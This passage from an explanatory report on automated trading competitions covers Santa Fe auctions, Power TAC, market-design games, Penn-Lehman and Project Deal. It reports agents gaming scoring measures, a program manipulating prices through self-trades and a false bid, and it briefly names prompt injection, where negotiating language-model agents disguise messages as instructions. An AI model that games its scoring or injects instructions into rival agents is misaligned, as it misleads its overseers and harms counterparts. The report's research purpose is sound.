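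A rule change alters the incentive if it makes the exploit less profitable than the agent's best alternative when it chooses. Several of these rules instead depended on something that often accompanied the exploit but could change independently of it. The storage charge depended on stocks, the German surcharge on the use of reserves, and Power TAC's premium on the price of energy already bought. Agents could therefore keep much of the profit despite the rules. The factor of 2.52 and the minimum of 1.25 times the average come closer to removing the exploit's advantage because they are based on what the agent would otherwise pay. Both leave exceptions, and an agent that can predict them may still profit.

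A rule change can also stop one exploit but allow another. The 2004 pricing formula stopped Deep Maize's block but not FreeAgent's, and the German rule of 2018 lowered extreme reserve prices but made it cheaper to be short. To anticipate this, an organiser needs to consider which strategies the new rule would make profitable.

The 2,670 simulated games could show that storage charges were too weak, but they could not be used to predict FreeAgent's tactic because none of them included a blocking agent. Open trial rounds can expose such tactics, as long as teams are willing to reveal them. The 2004 qualifying round lasted two weeks, long enough to show that the rush continued under the new rules, but FreeAgent's block became important only in the final.

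## Strategies that live off the behaviour of rivals

FreeAgent and the brokers that ran short of energy in Power TAC profited from weaknesses in the market rules. Other successful entrants profited from how their rivals bid or set prices, and would have earned far less if those rivals had behaved differently.

Researchers often call such results "emergent", but they use the word for three different things. Learned behaviour comes from a program's trial and error rather than from its designer. An unforeseen design is a strategy that an entrant designed but the organisers did not expect, such as TacTex's orders for 8,000 of each part on the opening day in 2003. An unintended market outcome is a result that no agent aimed for, such as the losses of all six agents in one heat that year.

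An organiser trying to prevent trouble may find an unforeseen design by reading an agent's code before the first game. Learned behaviour appears only once the agent has run, and an unintended market outcome may not be visible in any single agent.

### How a deal came about at Santa Fe

In the Santa Fe double auction, each buyer had a private value for every unit it could buy, and each seller had a private cost for every unit it could sell. A buyer's profit was its value minus the price, and a seller's profit was the price minus its cost. The Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), a guide for prospective entrants, gives the trading rules:

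1. All buyers may bid and all sellers may make offers at the same moment. A new bid must be higher than the current best bid, and a new offer must be lower than the current best offer.
2. Everyone learns who bid or offered what. The highest bid and the lowest offer stand.
3. The buyer with the highest bid may accept the lowest offer, and the seller with the lowest offer may accept the highest bid. If both accept, a random draw decides which of the two prices applies.
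4. After a deal, both standing prices lapse and the bidding starts afresh. Without a deal, they remain and the traders return to step 1.

The organisers shared out $10,000 in prize money in proportion to trading profits, so a program could earn something without finishing first.

### Kaplan's program

The winner among the 30 programs, entered by Todd Kaplan, spent most of its time waiting while the others bid. It took the deal once the best bid and the best offer were close together, or when the market was about to close. *BSE* (2018), which describes a simulated stock exchange, calls it a sniper. The runner-up worked in a very similar way, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009).

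Suppose a waiting buyer values a unit at 230, and its rivals have brought the best bid up to 196 and the best offer down to 200. The waiting buyer bids 200, which makes it the highest bidder and gives it the right to accept the offer. It earns 30. The rival that had raised its bid to 196 gets nothing and has to start again.

In *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, Posada and López-Paredes (2008) describe a version of such a buyer that buys if time is running out or if the best offer is below the lowest recent price. It also buys if the offer is below the previous period's highest price, the gap between bid and offer is small, and the deal brings a minimum profit. The traders in their simulations counted a gap as small if it was below a threshold of 1.25% to 3.75% of the offer. The threshold in the example is 2%.

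These conditions let the program profit from both good and bad rivals. Competent traders close the gap between bid and offer by competing with one another, and the waiting program then trades at the price they reach. If an incompetent seller offers a unit far too cheaply, the program buys it at once.

Kaplan wrote the rule himself, so his program's behaviour was not learned. The organisers' guide had partly foreseen the strategy. It mentioned that a trader could hang behind the leaders and jump in just before a deal, but warned that this required good knowledge of how the others would probably behave. The warning turned out to be wrong. Chen and Tai recall in *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets* that the winner neither predicted prices nor adapted to its opponents. It didn't need to, because the standing bid and offer gave it enough information. Other equally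 simple programs did badly, so simplicity alone does not explain the win.

### Efficiency without clever traders

The tournament's high efficiency was unintended but welcome. Efficiency is the traders' combined profit as a share of the largest combined profit they could have made. Miller and colleagues report that prices typically converged to the competitive level, where the number of units buyers want equals the number sellers will supply, and that the results were nearly 100% efficient. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* is a little less favourable, reporting that the programs were somewhat less efficient than human traders overall, and about 97% efficient in experiments that excluded the worst-performing programs.

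Sniping does not necessarily reduce efficiency, because the price only determines how the buyer and seller split the gain from a deal. If the seller's cost is 100, a buyer that values the unit at 230 creates a gain of 130 whatever it pays. Efficiency falls if the sniper takes the deal from a trader that would have created a larger gain. If the rival that bid 196 had valued the unit at 250 and found no other seller, the sniper would have reduced the combined profit by 20.

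High efficiency is also weak evidence that the programs are skilled. The economists Gode and Sunder simulated traders that picked prices at random, except that they avoided losses, and *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* reproduces their results. Across five markets, these traders' average efficiency ranged from 97.1% to 99.9%, compared with 90.2% to 100% for humans. Much of the efficiency therefore comes from the double auction's rules.

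### When most traders wait

A program that waits to accept a price depends on another trader to name one. To see what would happen as this strategy spread, Rust and colleagues ran further simulations in which profitable programs became more common and unprofitable ones rarer. Kaplan's program, which used this strategy, did best while the types were roughly equal in number, so its share grew. Once it was in the majority, overall efficiency was low, and the population cycled instead of settling.

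Posada and López-Paredes looked for the point at which waiting becomes a problem. Their market had ten buyers and ten sellers, and each could use one of three strategies. The first was to wait. The second, ZIP, raises or lowers its profit margin according to which recent offers other traders accepted. The third, GD, uses past offers to estimate the chance that others will accept each price, then chooses the price with the highest expected profit. The 20 traders can be divided among the three strategies in 231 ways.

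Waiting traders earned more than ZIP and GD traders in every mix. When fewer than half of the traders waited, prices converged to the competitive level. When half or more waited, prices did not converge and the market collapsed, unless equal numbers of buyers and sellers waited. That exception cannot hold when all 20 traders wait, because nobody would name a price.

The division matters because if every trader on one side waits, the other side has to name every price. In one test, ten waiting buyers earned more than the ten GD sellers they faced, even though the buyers' values meant they should have earned nothing at the competitive price.

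The researchers then let the traders change strategy between periods. In one version, a trader with below-average profits was likely to copy whichever strategy had earned the most on average. In the other, a trader whose results had worsened used its own record to estimate what each strategy would have earned. The table shows how widely prices varied in the final period, the 15th, as a percentage of the competitive price.

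| Market | Traders copy the most profitable strategy | Traders learn from their own results |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers and sellers evenly matched | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| All the expected profit on the sellers' side | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| All the expected profit on the buyers' side | 9.3 | 2.2 |

Copying led most traders to wait, and prices did not settle. Traders that learned from their own results came to use a mixture of strategies, and those strategies earned similar profits in the evenly matched market.

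The copying traders made the same mistake as a buyer that copies the rushing buyers in the four-buyer example. The waiting traders' lead did not show what another trader would earn by joining them. A trader gets a better estimate if it calculates what it could have earned itself by acting differently, and it needs less information about the others to do so.

### Programs that no one wrote

Kaplan's strategy lost its lead once better opponents arrived. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes experiments by the IBM researchers Tesauro and Das, in which ZIP and GD did better than Kaplan's program under several variants of the rules. Posada and López-Paredes found otherwise, although they took the settings for their waiting traders from the same IBM work. The two groups' markets differed in other ways, so the ranking probably depends on details of the market.

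Chen and Tai reused the Santa Fe rules, with four buyers and four sellers in each market. They drew 1,000 random line-ups from eleven strategies, including Kaplan's, and ran each for 1,000 trading days. GD earned the most on average, though its profits varied a lot.

They then added traders whose rules came from genetic programming. Each of these traders starts with a set of random rules, uses one a day and records the profit. After every rule has had a chance to be used, the program combines and mutates the successful ones to make a new set. With 50 rules each, these traders eventually earned more than GD, but they needed hundreds of days or more to become good.

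The traders learned this behaviour in the strict sense, since Chen and Tai wrote the method of improvement but not the rules it produced. Chen and Tai could not fully explain the results. Traders with 50 rules developed more complex ones against stronger opponents, while those with 5 or 20 did not. Chen and Tai suspect that the extra complexity was useful, but they say they cannot be sure without better ways to trace how the rules evolved, because genetic programming often produces needlessly long rules.

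### AgentUDE's exit penalties

AgentUDE, the newest of the seven brokers in the 2014 Power TAC final, won by earning the largest profit. Its advantage came mainly from the contracts it offered to households and businesses, since all the brokers paid similar wholesale prices for electricity.

Power TAC let brokers charge customers a penalty for leaving a tariff early. AgentUDE added this penalty whenever its tariff was the cheapest on the market. Its designers wanted to provoke other brokers into undercutting it and to get customers to switch. Customers who left early paid AgentUDE the penalty.

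An example with invented numbers shows when the tactic is profitable. Suppose a household will use another 1,200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) before its contract ends. AgentUDE charges it 5.7 cents per kWh, pays 5.5 cents per kWh for the energy and has set a penalty of €3. A rival pays the same for energy.

| Rival's price | Customer's saving | After the penalty | Customer's decision | AgentUDE's profit | Rival's profit |
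|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 cents | €1.20 | −€1.80 | Stays | €2.40 | €0 |
| 5.4 cents | €3.60 | €0.60 | Leaves | €3.00 | −€1.20 |

A customer will stay with AgentUDE if the rival's price is only slightly lower, because leaving would mean paying the penalty. If the rival cuts its price far enough to win the customer anyway, it loses money, while AgentUDE earns more from the penalty than it would have earned by supplying the electricity.

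AgentUDE gains from a customer's departure only if the penalty is larger than the profit it gives up. A customer who takes such a penalty into account will leave only for a price below AgentUDE's costs. The rival must therefore have cheaper energy, as TacTex and cwiBroker sometimes did through the balancing market, or sell at a loss. The tactic would be easier if customers overlooked the penalty. Even a smaller penalty recovers part of the profit from a customer AgentUDE would have lost anyway.

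Penalties and related tariff payments made up 20% to 25% of AgentUDE's cash, and a larger share in games with eight brokers. The tactic needed customers willing to switch and rivals that competed hard on price. AgentUDE also had to offer good tariffs itself, or it would have had no customers to lose. It also helped that Power TAC's customers responded readily to new tariffs at the start of a game, though they became more reluctant to switch later.

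Tests against one rival at a time showed how much the income depended on the opponent. AgentUDE collected the most from the strong competitors TacTex, CrocodileAgent and cwiBroker, and less from Mertacor, Maxon and coldbroker. The final fits this pattern. Counting the default broker supplied by the organisers, AgentUDE came first in the games with five and eight brokers but only third in the games with three, where there was less competition to provoke.

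As far as anyone can tell, nobody foresaw AgentUDE's tactic. The organisers had provided for exit penalties, but no broker had used them this way before. Only one other broker in the final, TacTex, earned anything from tariff fees. Whether the tactic also exploited a loophole depends on what exit penalties are for. If they are meant to protect a broker that has made plans for a customer, deliberately provoking customers to leave defeats that purpose.

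AgentUDE's strategy would probably work less well if every broker adopted it. If all the cheapest tariffs carried penalties, a broker would need a much larger price cut to win a customer, so fewer customers would switch and pay penalties. Like Kaplan's program, AgentUDE did best among rivals that behaved differently.

### Markets that competed for traders

In the 2007 market design game, each entrant's program acted as a market, and these markets benefited from one another's fees and unwanted customers. Each trading day, the platform's buyers and sellers chose one of the competing markets, mostly returning to those where they had made good profits but occasionally trying others. A market could charge traders for registering, for information, for each bid or offer, for each deal, or for a share of their profits.

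The organisers scored each market on three equally weighted measures. Market share was the proportion of all traders who used the market, and profit share was its proportion of all the markets' profits that day. Transaction success was the proportion of the bids and offers the market received that led to a deal. Only some days counted, and the organisers kept these secret so that a market had to perform well throughout.

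Entrants could tailor their strategies to each measure. Transaction success, for instance, counted deals regardless of their value. Suppose a market has bids of 120 and 90 and offers of 80 and 110. The usual method matches the bid of 120 with the offer of 80, which produces one deal with a gain of 40, and half of the bids and offers succeed. If the market instead matches 120 with 110 and 90 with 80, every bid and offer succeeds, but the combined gain is only 20.

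Two entrants, IAMwildCAT and Mertacor, used this kind of matching. Mertacor's version greatly reduced the profits of traders who could have dealt at the competitive price, and those traders went elsewhere. IAMwildCAT, the eventual winner, did not use it in the early rounds of each day, when most of the valuable deals took place, so it could raise its success rate later in the day without reducing those traders' profits much.

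Each market's profit score was its share of the total profit, so a market could score well on a day when every market earned almost nothing. If the other markets together made 5, a market that also made 5 got half of the total. IAMwildCAT was the only entrant that tracked the combined profit, which allowed it to take a large share with modest fees while its rivals charged little to attract traders.

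Entrants planned around the start and end of a game even though the scoring days were secret. Niu, Cai and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing Effective Auction Mechanisms*, examined the code of nine of the ten finalists. Eight charged less at the start, while traders were still exploring, and five charged more as the end approached.

### What the rerun showed

The tournament's ranking partly reflected reliability. Technical problems kept TacTex and MANX out of some games, and the organisers banned several teams from parts of others for invalid fees or too many reconnections. Niu and colleagues therefore ran ten new games of 500 days each, with 400 traders and the eight markets they could get to work. They corrected invalid fees instead of banning the market, and they scored every day.

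| Market | Place in the tournament | Average score in the new games | Notable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAMwildCAT | 1 | 240 | Extra matching only after the early rounds |
| PSUCAT | 2 | 209 | Sharp rise in its charge on profits from mid-game |
| jackaroo | 4 | 183 | Sharp rise in its charge on profits from mid-game |
| CrocodileAgent | 3 | 180 | High charge on profits |
| TacTex | 9 | 167 | Charged only for bids and offers |
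| MANX | 10 | 140 | High and erratic fees of several kinds |
| PersianCat | 6 | 129 | Took 100% of traders' profits |
| Mertacor | 8 | 100 | No fees for about 200 days |

IAMwildCAT's win is well supported, since it led by 31 points and its scores hardly varied. The scores of jackaroo and CrocodileAgent are too close to show which agent was better. TacTex, previously ninth, came fifth of the eight agents, mainly because it could now take part in every game.

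The logs also show that about half of the buyers in every market were well placed at the start. These buyers soon left PersianCat, which took all of their profits, and CrocodileAgent, which took a smaller but still high share. Poorly placed traders seldom made a deal, so they had little reason to mind a charge on profits. They did avoid registration and information fees, which they would have owed even without making a deal.

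IAMwildCAT and jackaroo constantly charged one or both of those fees and lost the most poorly placed traders. Many such traders gathered at Mertacor, which was free. They raised its market share but made it harder for Mertacor to match the bids and offers it received. When Mertacor began charging a high registration fee around day 200, almost all of them left.

Mertacor also had a bug. Niu and colleagues found that it dropped all unmatched bids and offers each time it completed a round of deals, while the server still treated them as active. The traders who had placed them could then neither improve their prices nor submit new ones. A designer who saw only the scores might have blamed Mertacor's matching strategy for all of the damage.

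All three meanings of "emergent" apply to this game. The traders learned to avoid PersianCat, since the organisers had programmed them to seek profit but not to shun any particular market. No one intended the way traders sorted themselves across eight markets. IAMwildCAT was deliberately designed to use the profit measure. The organisers may not have foreseen this, although they clearly expected some gaming, since they kept the scoring days secret.

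### When offers are private

Kaplan's program, AgentUDE and IAMwildCAT all used prices or results that everyone could see. Factories in the Supply Chain Management League negotiate in private, so an agent there cannot directly copy Kaplan's tactic of watching two rivals approach a price and then taking the deal from one of them.

But the league's teams can read the code of earlier agents, so a team could in principle tailor its agent to a known opponent's habits before the first negotiation.

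## When markets of automated agents become unstable

Prices usually did not settle in double auctions where half or more of the traders waited for someone else to name a price, as Kaplan's program did. Most people would call such a market unstable, and would also use the word for a share price that suddenly jumps for no good reason or a game in which every agent loses money. These three problems have different causes and need different measurements.

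A sudden price excursion is a jump away from the price that the traders' own valuations would support. To detect one, researchers need a reference price, such as the price of the same share on another exchange, and have to track the gap between the two prices from moment to moment. The jumps in hotel prices in the 2000 travel game were excursions.

Lasting collective losses show up in the agents' accounts, even if prices seem stable. To test for them, researchers can add up all the agents' profits over many games and compare the total with what the agents would have earned with other strategies, as Estelle and colleagues did for the 2003 supply chain game. The comparison is needed because agents can also lose money together through bad luck.

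The mix of strategies, or their ranking, may also never settle. Researchers can let agents switch strategies and see whether the proportions stop changing, or run the same strategies in many proportions and see whether the same one keeps winning. One good result does not show that a market is stable. The Santa Fe auction, for instance, lost its high efficiency once copies of Kaplan's program were in the majority.

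### A simulated exchange tied to a real one

The Penn-Lehman Automated Trading Project, run by the University of Pennsylvania with a trading group at the bank Lehman Brothers, had a ready-made reference price. Its simulator, described in *The Penn-Lehman Automated Trading Project* (Kearns and Ortiz, 2003), mixed orders from competing programs with the orders arriving at Island, a real electronic exchange that handled about one in seven trades in NASDAQ shares.

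Traders on such exchanges mostly use limit orders, which state a quantity and the worst acceptable price. Unfilled orders wait in an order book. The bid is the highest waiting buy price, and the ask is the lowest waiting sell price. A new buy order at or above the ask trades immediately with the cheapest sell orders, then with the next cheapest, so a very large order gets steadily worse prices.

In the spring of 2003, 14 programs traded Microsoft shares for ten days in two separate pools of seven. No program could hold or owe more than 100,000 shares, worth about $2.5 million. The simulated price nearly always stayed within three cents of the price on Island.

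The exceptions came from a program called SimpleTrend, which often bought or sold close to 100,000 shares at once. On one typical day, its orders caused three sudden jumps in the simulated price. SimpleTrend lost an average of $24,467 a day, which benefited the programs on the other side of its trades.

These excursions were short, partly because other programs traded against them. The design also helped, because the traders on Island never saw the simulated orders and kept sending orders near the real price whatever the programs did. In a real market, some of those traders might have joined a rush to buy or sell.

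An earlier contest that year shows why losses alone do not prove that agents have harmed one another. *News and Notes for the Penn-Lehman Automated Trading Project* (Kearns, 2003) records a day in March when Microsoft's shares rose and all six remaining programs lost money. In the two-program final, both programs bet heavily on a fall and lost badly when the shares rallied. Because both were betting on an outside price, each might have lost about as much if it had traded alone.

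### Lifting the whole market

By 2005 the project's contests relied much less on real orders. Programs traded mainly against one another, standard strategies supplied by the organisers, and a background program that kept the market active by placing orders at set distances from the current bid and ask.

Rahul Savani and Ben Veal, doctoral students at the London School of Economics, won that year's May contest by moving the price themselves. Kearns (2005), in *News and Notes for the Penn-Lehman Automated Trading Project*, explains the method, which is easiest to follow with some invented numbers:

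1. The sell side of the book holds 1,000 shares at an average price of $25.20. The program buys them all for $25,200, which leaves no sell orders.
2. It places a buy order at $29.99 and a sell order at $30.00. Since every other buy order is near $25, these two become the new bid and ask.
3. It trades a few shares with itself, so that the last recorded price is also about $30.
4. Rivals that always bid one cent below the current bid now offer $29.98. The program gradually sells them its 1,000 shares and makes nearly $4,800.

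Savani and Veal's program won by a wide margin in every set of simulations, including one without the background program or the standard strategies. Only two other programs made a profit against it, both written by the team that had won the previous contest. Nearly all the others placed orders relative to the current price without checking whether that price was reasonable.

A Wall Street colleague of Kearns thought one strategy was unlikely to control a real market so completely, because human traders would notice the odd price. The colleague thought this was more likely with shares that few people trade, and told Kearns about a real program that had made a similar mistake. The program compared share prices with the price of a futures contract, a deal to buy or sell at a later date. When the futures exchange paused trading after a steep fall, its data feed showed a bid of 0.00. The program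 treated this as a real price and began selling the related shares aggressively. People soon noticed and shut it down.

### When a small change stays small

A year later, Kearns and three co-authors published *(In)Stability Properties of Limit Order Dynamics* (Even-Dar, Kakade and colleagues, 2006), a theory of when a small disturbance in an order book can grow. The paper compares two kinds of trader. An absolute trader chooses a price without looking at the order book, for example from an estimate of what the company is worth. A relative trader chooses a distance from the current bid or ask, such as one cent above the bid.

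The model is a fixed sequence of orders to buy, sell or cancel, each for one share. The researchers change the price in one order, rerun the sequence and compare the outcomes.

If all the traders are absolute, the two order books never differ by more than one order on each side, however long the sequence. Suppose the changed order buys a share that would otherwise have stayed in the book. A later buyer who would have taken that share either takes the next one or has to wait. The difference passes from one order to another without growing, so the sets of orders that trade in the two runs differ by at most two.

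Prices are also stable if the book is well filled. Let *s* be the largest gap, at any time after the change, between the second-lowest sell price and the second-highest buy price. The closing price then moves by at most *s*, and the average price by at most

2 × (highest price + *s*) ÷ (number of shares traded) + *s*

With a highest price of $25, 100,000 shares traded and an *s* of one cent, the average price can move by little more than one cent. When the gap is wide, one order can change the average greatly, even if every trader is absolute. Suppose sellers ask $10 and buyers offer $20, and each trade takes place at the price of the order that was already waiting. If the first seller's price is changed to one too high for anyone to accept, a buyer can be left waiting instead of a seller, and every later trade then takes place at $20 instead of $10.

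Relative traders have no such protection, as one of the paper's examples shows. The book starts with two buy orders at 10, two sell orders at 12 and two more at 112. The following orders then arrive:

| Incoming orders | If the first buyer matches the bid | If the first buyer bids one above it |
|---|---|---|
| First buy order | Waits at 10 | Waits at 11 |
| Two buy orders, each one above the bid | One waits at 11, the other buys at 12 | Both buy at 12, leaving only the sell orders at 112 |
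| 200 sell orders at the current ask | All wait at 12 | All wait at 112 |
| 200 buy orders, each one above the bid | All buy at 12 | 100 push the bid up to 111, then 100 buy at 112 |
| Closing price | 12 | 112 |

Changing one order by one unit moves the closing price by 100. The 100 buyers that push up the bid behave like the programs that followed Savani and Veal's false price, except that nobody here is trying to manipulate the market.

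The researchers constructed this sequence to produce a large effect, so they also used real orders for Amazon, Nvidia and Qualcomm shares from about 250 trading days in 2003. In each of 1,000 trials per day, they deleted one randomly chosen order, replayed the day up to 3 p.m. and measured the change. They ran the trials once with orders at their original prices and once with every price converted into a distance from the bid or ask. The table gives the average changes after the researchers removed orders that traders had later cancelled.

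| Stock | Closing price, absolute | Closing price, relative | Shares traded, absolute | Shares traded, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.077% | 1.10% | 0.087% | 0.69% |
| Nvidia | 0.0003% | 0.45% | 0.09% | 0.73% |
| Qualcomm | 0.0006% | 1.05% | 0.06% | 0.58% |

Deleting one order from a day's trading moved Qualcomm's closing price by about 1% when all traders set their prices relative to the current bid and ask. The effect on the number of shares traded was less dramatic, at eight to ten times the figure for traders who set prices independently of the current bid and ask. With cancelled orders included, it rose to between 9% and 17%, perhaps because the replay could fill both a cancelled order and its replacement.

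The data do not show which traders were relative, so these figures do not measure how fragile the real market was in 2003. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore tried mixtures, treating each order as absolute with a fixed probability. The change in the average price shrank as that probability rose, and a small minority of absolute orders was enough for most of the reduction. The number of shares traded, however, was most sensitive when only some of the orders were absolute, and the researchers could not explain why.

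The theory may explain why the Penn-Lehman contests of 2003 and 2005 turned out so differently. Within the simulation, Island's orders in 2003 counted as absolute, because their prices did not depend on what the programs had done. In 2005 there were far fewer such orders, and a false price could last long enough for someone to profit from it. Any agent instructed to beat the best current offer by a small amount is a relative trader, whether it is a simple script or a language model.

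### A price war with 233 cuts

Prices can also swing repeatedly without any disturbance. IBM researchers found this in the late 1990s when they simulated "pricebots", programs that set a shop's prices automatically. They expected shops to adopt pricebots once customers had "shopbots", which search many sellers for the lowest price.

*Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) describes a market in which five sellers offer the same product. The product costs each seller $0.50 to make, and no buyer will pay more than $1. Three-quarters of buyers use a shopbot and buy from the cheapest seller, while the rest pick a seller at random. Out of 1,000 buyers, the cheapest seller therefore gets 800 (750 with shopbots and 50 without), and each of the others gets 50.

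From time to time, each pricebot chooses the price that would earn it the most if the other four didn't change theirs. That price is always either $1 or just below a rival's price, by the smallest possible step of $0.002. The table shows one cycle, with profits per 1,000 buyers.

| Stage | Lowest price | Cheapest seller's profit | Profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller undercuts four that charge $1 | $0.998 | $398.40 | $25.00 |
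| About halfway down | $0.750 | $200.00 | About $13 |
| After the last cut | $0.532 | $25.60 | About $2 |
| The other four have returned to $1 | $0.532 | $25.60 | $25.00 |
| The cheapest seller raises its price | $0.998 | $398.40 | $25.00 |

The price war ends at $0.532 because a seller would then earn more by returning to $1 than by cutting again. Cutting to $0.530 would earn 800 × $0.030 = $24, while charging $1 earns 50 × $0.50 = $25 from the buyers who don't compare prices. The other sellers also go back up to $1. The last one still at the low price can then raise it to $0.998 and remain the cheapest, which starts the next round of 233 cuts.

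The exact turning point is the price *p* at which the two choices are equally good: 800 × (*p* − 0.50) = 25, so *p* = $0.53125. No fixed set of prices is a Nash equilibrium in this market, but there is a mixed equilibrium in which every seller draws its price at random from a particular distribution.

In the simulations, each seller earned an average of $51.50 per 1,000 buyers during these endless price wars, about twice the $25.50 each earned when all five used the mixed equilibrium. Buyers paid the difference, because prices were far above the floor for much of each cycle.

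Sellers can also settle on a strategy while prices keep moving. In a similar market, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, compared this undercutting rule with two others. One draws prices from the mixed equilibrium, and the second ignores rivals and keeps moving its price in the same direction for as long as its profit rises. Five sellers using the second rule kept prices high and earned 0.0387 each, close to the 0.05 that a cartel would have earned. A single undercutter competing with four of them earned 0.0690, so every seller had a reason to switch. When all five undercut, each earned 0.0337, and a seller that switched to either of the other rules would have earned less than half as much. Universal undercutting is therefore an equilibrium among these three rules, even though prices never stop moving.

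Both papers predicted that sellers would race to change prices faster, because the seller that changed its prices most often earned the most. Kephart and colleagues calculated that if more than a dozen booksellers each checked a million titles every ten minutes, a shopbot (a price comparison service) could receive over a billion requests a day and might fail before the market did. They suggested that shopbots charge for each request.

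More foresight shortened the price wars. Kephart and colleagues gave one of two sellers Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each price will earn now and later, with later profits counting for less. In this version production cost nothing, and the best price for a monopolist was 0.50. Once the undercutting rival's price fell below 0.196, the learning seller cut its own price straight to 0.037. The rival then returned to 0.50, so the learning seller skipped the least profitable part of the cycle. Its average profit rose from 0.0892 to 0.1089, and its rival's rose almost as much.

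When both sellers learned, prices never fell below 0.44 and both earned even more. Their pricing rules never became completely stable, because each seller was adapting to a rival that was also changing. Prices were steadier, but buyers no longer got the low prices that had been part of the cycle.

### The best double-auction strategy loses its title

For more than a decade, researchers thought the best strategy for a double auction was Krishnen Vytelingum's Adaptive-Aggressive strategy (AA), introduced in 2006. It had beaten human traders and the other published programs, including ZIP and GDX, an extended version of GD that plans further ahead.

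The evidence came from fewer than 30,000 simulated sessions, which covered only some of the possible mixes of strategies. In *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, Snashall and Cliff (2019) credit a master's student, Daniel Vach, with first questioning the result in 2015. Vach tested AA, GDX and ZIP in 28 proportions, 25 of which included at least two of the strategies. GDX performed best in 14 of those 25, AA in ten and ZIP in one.

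Snashall and Cliff then ran more than a million sessions, with 16 buyers and 16 sellers in each market. They divided these traders among four strategies and ran 100 sessions for every possible split. Three of the strategies were always AA, GDX and a relative of ZIP. The fourth was either ZIP or ZIC, the rule from Gode and Sunder's experiments that picks random prices but avoids losses. The scores measure how much of its expected profit each strategy earned, averaged over several markets.

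| Market conditions | Fourth strategy | AA | GDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant supply and demand, all traders resupplied together | ZIP | 99.73% | 98.85% |
| Constant supply and demand, all traders resupplied together | ZIC | 95.14% | 95.82% |
| Constant supply and demand, traders resupplied at random times | ZIP | 99.01% | 99.87% |
| Constant supply and demand, traders resupplied at random times | ZIC | 95.28% | 98.19% |
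| Changing supply and demand | ZIP | 89.98% | 93.82% |
| Changing supply and demand | ZIC | 85.10% | 89.78% |

In the first two rows, AA leads GDX when the fourth strategy is ZIP and trails it when the fourth strategy is ZIC, although the differences are small. AA and GDX are the same in both rows, so their order depends on which other strategies are in the market.

In markets with changing supply and demand, GDX scored higher than AA every time, and all but two of the differences were statistically significant. In the simplest markets, AA still leads in one of the two comparisons. Snashall and Cliff's conclusion that GDX "routinely and reliably dominates AA" therefore fits the changing markets but is too strong for the simplest ones, and it is safer to conclude that neither strategy is best in all conditions.

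### Markets that do not wait for an answer

Snashall and Cliff's simulator paused the market while each program chose a price, however long that took. On a real exchange, a faster program may take the deal before a slower one finishes its calculation.

In *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, Rollins and Cliff (2020) rebuilt the simulator so that all the programs ran at the same time with roughly equal shares of the processor. A simple program could then send several orders while a complex one was still computing its first. They tested the strategies in pairs, in 19 proportions from 1:19 to 19:1, with 500 sessions for each proportion. A strategy won a session if its traders made a higher average profit than the other strategy's traders.

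| Pair | Wins when the market waits | Wins when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AA against ZIC | 7,095 to 2,405 | 7,370 to 2,130 |
| AA against ZIP | 7,581 to 1,739 | 4,383 to 5,117 |
| GDX against ZIC | 5,517 to 3,988 | 4,300 to 5,199 |
| GDX against ZIP | 6,538 to 2,962 | 2,574 to 6,926 |

Three of the four results reversed. GDX, which had beaten AA in most of Snashall and Cliff's tests, now lost to a random rule that takes one line of code. The exact order may not carry over to real exchanges, because a program's speed depends on its code and the computer it runs on, and a firm could write a faster version of GDX. But a comparison that ignores reaction time can pick the wrong winner. This could matter for language model agents, which may take seconds to answer, if researchers test them in markets that pause for each decision.

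The proportion of traders using each strategy affected the results here too. Even in the market that did not wait, AA beat ZIP when only a few traders used AA, but lost when most did. Between GDX and ZIC, the strategy used by fewer traders tended to win in both versions of the simulator.

Rollins and Cliff doubt that any strategy can be the best in a realistic market. Their results support that doubt, but do not show that traders would keep switching strategies forever. As with the four buyers, a strategy's win does not show what a trader would gain by switching. The advantage of being in the minority might even lead traders to a stable mixture of GDX and ZIC.

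## How language model agents bargain with one another

The programs that Rollins and Cliff compared could send each other only prices. Language model agents usually write to one another in ordinary sentences, so they have more to misunderstand and more ways to influence a rival.

The rules of a double auction define what a bid of 196 means and when two prices make a deal. A conversation may have no such rules, so an agent has to work out whether "I could maybe do $60" is an offer. Even the terms of a finished deal can be unclear. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used a language model to extract the terms from thousands of negotiations. They found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had put a price per unit where the total payment belonged.

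An agent can also try to persuade, by pointing out a bicycle's faults, flattering the seller or pleading poverty. None of this would affect a ZIP trader. Because a language model receives both its principal's instructions and its rivals' messages as text, a rival can also try to make the model obey a message disguised as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

### The same goods, sold by two models

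Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market of this kind with real goods. In December 2025, Claude, the company's language model, briefly interviewed each of 69 employees in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then traded in a channel on Slack, an office messaging service. Software prompted them in random order to advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal, and no person could intervene.

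Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants didn't find out which market was real until they had answered a survey. Agents in the real market closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the goods in person.

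The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
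| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12. They come from comparing the same items across all four markets. Opus sellers had an advantage of $3.64 in a narrower comparison of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

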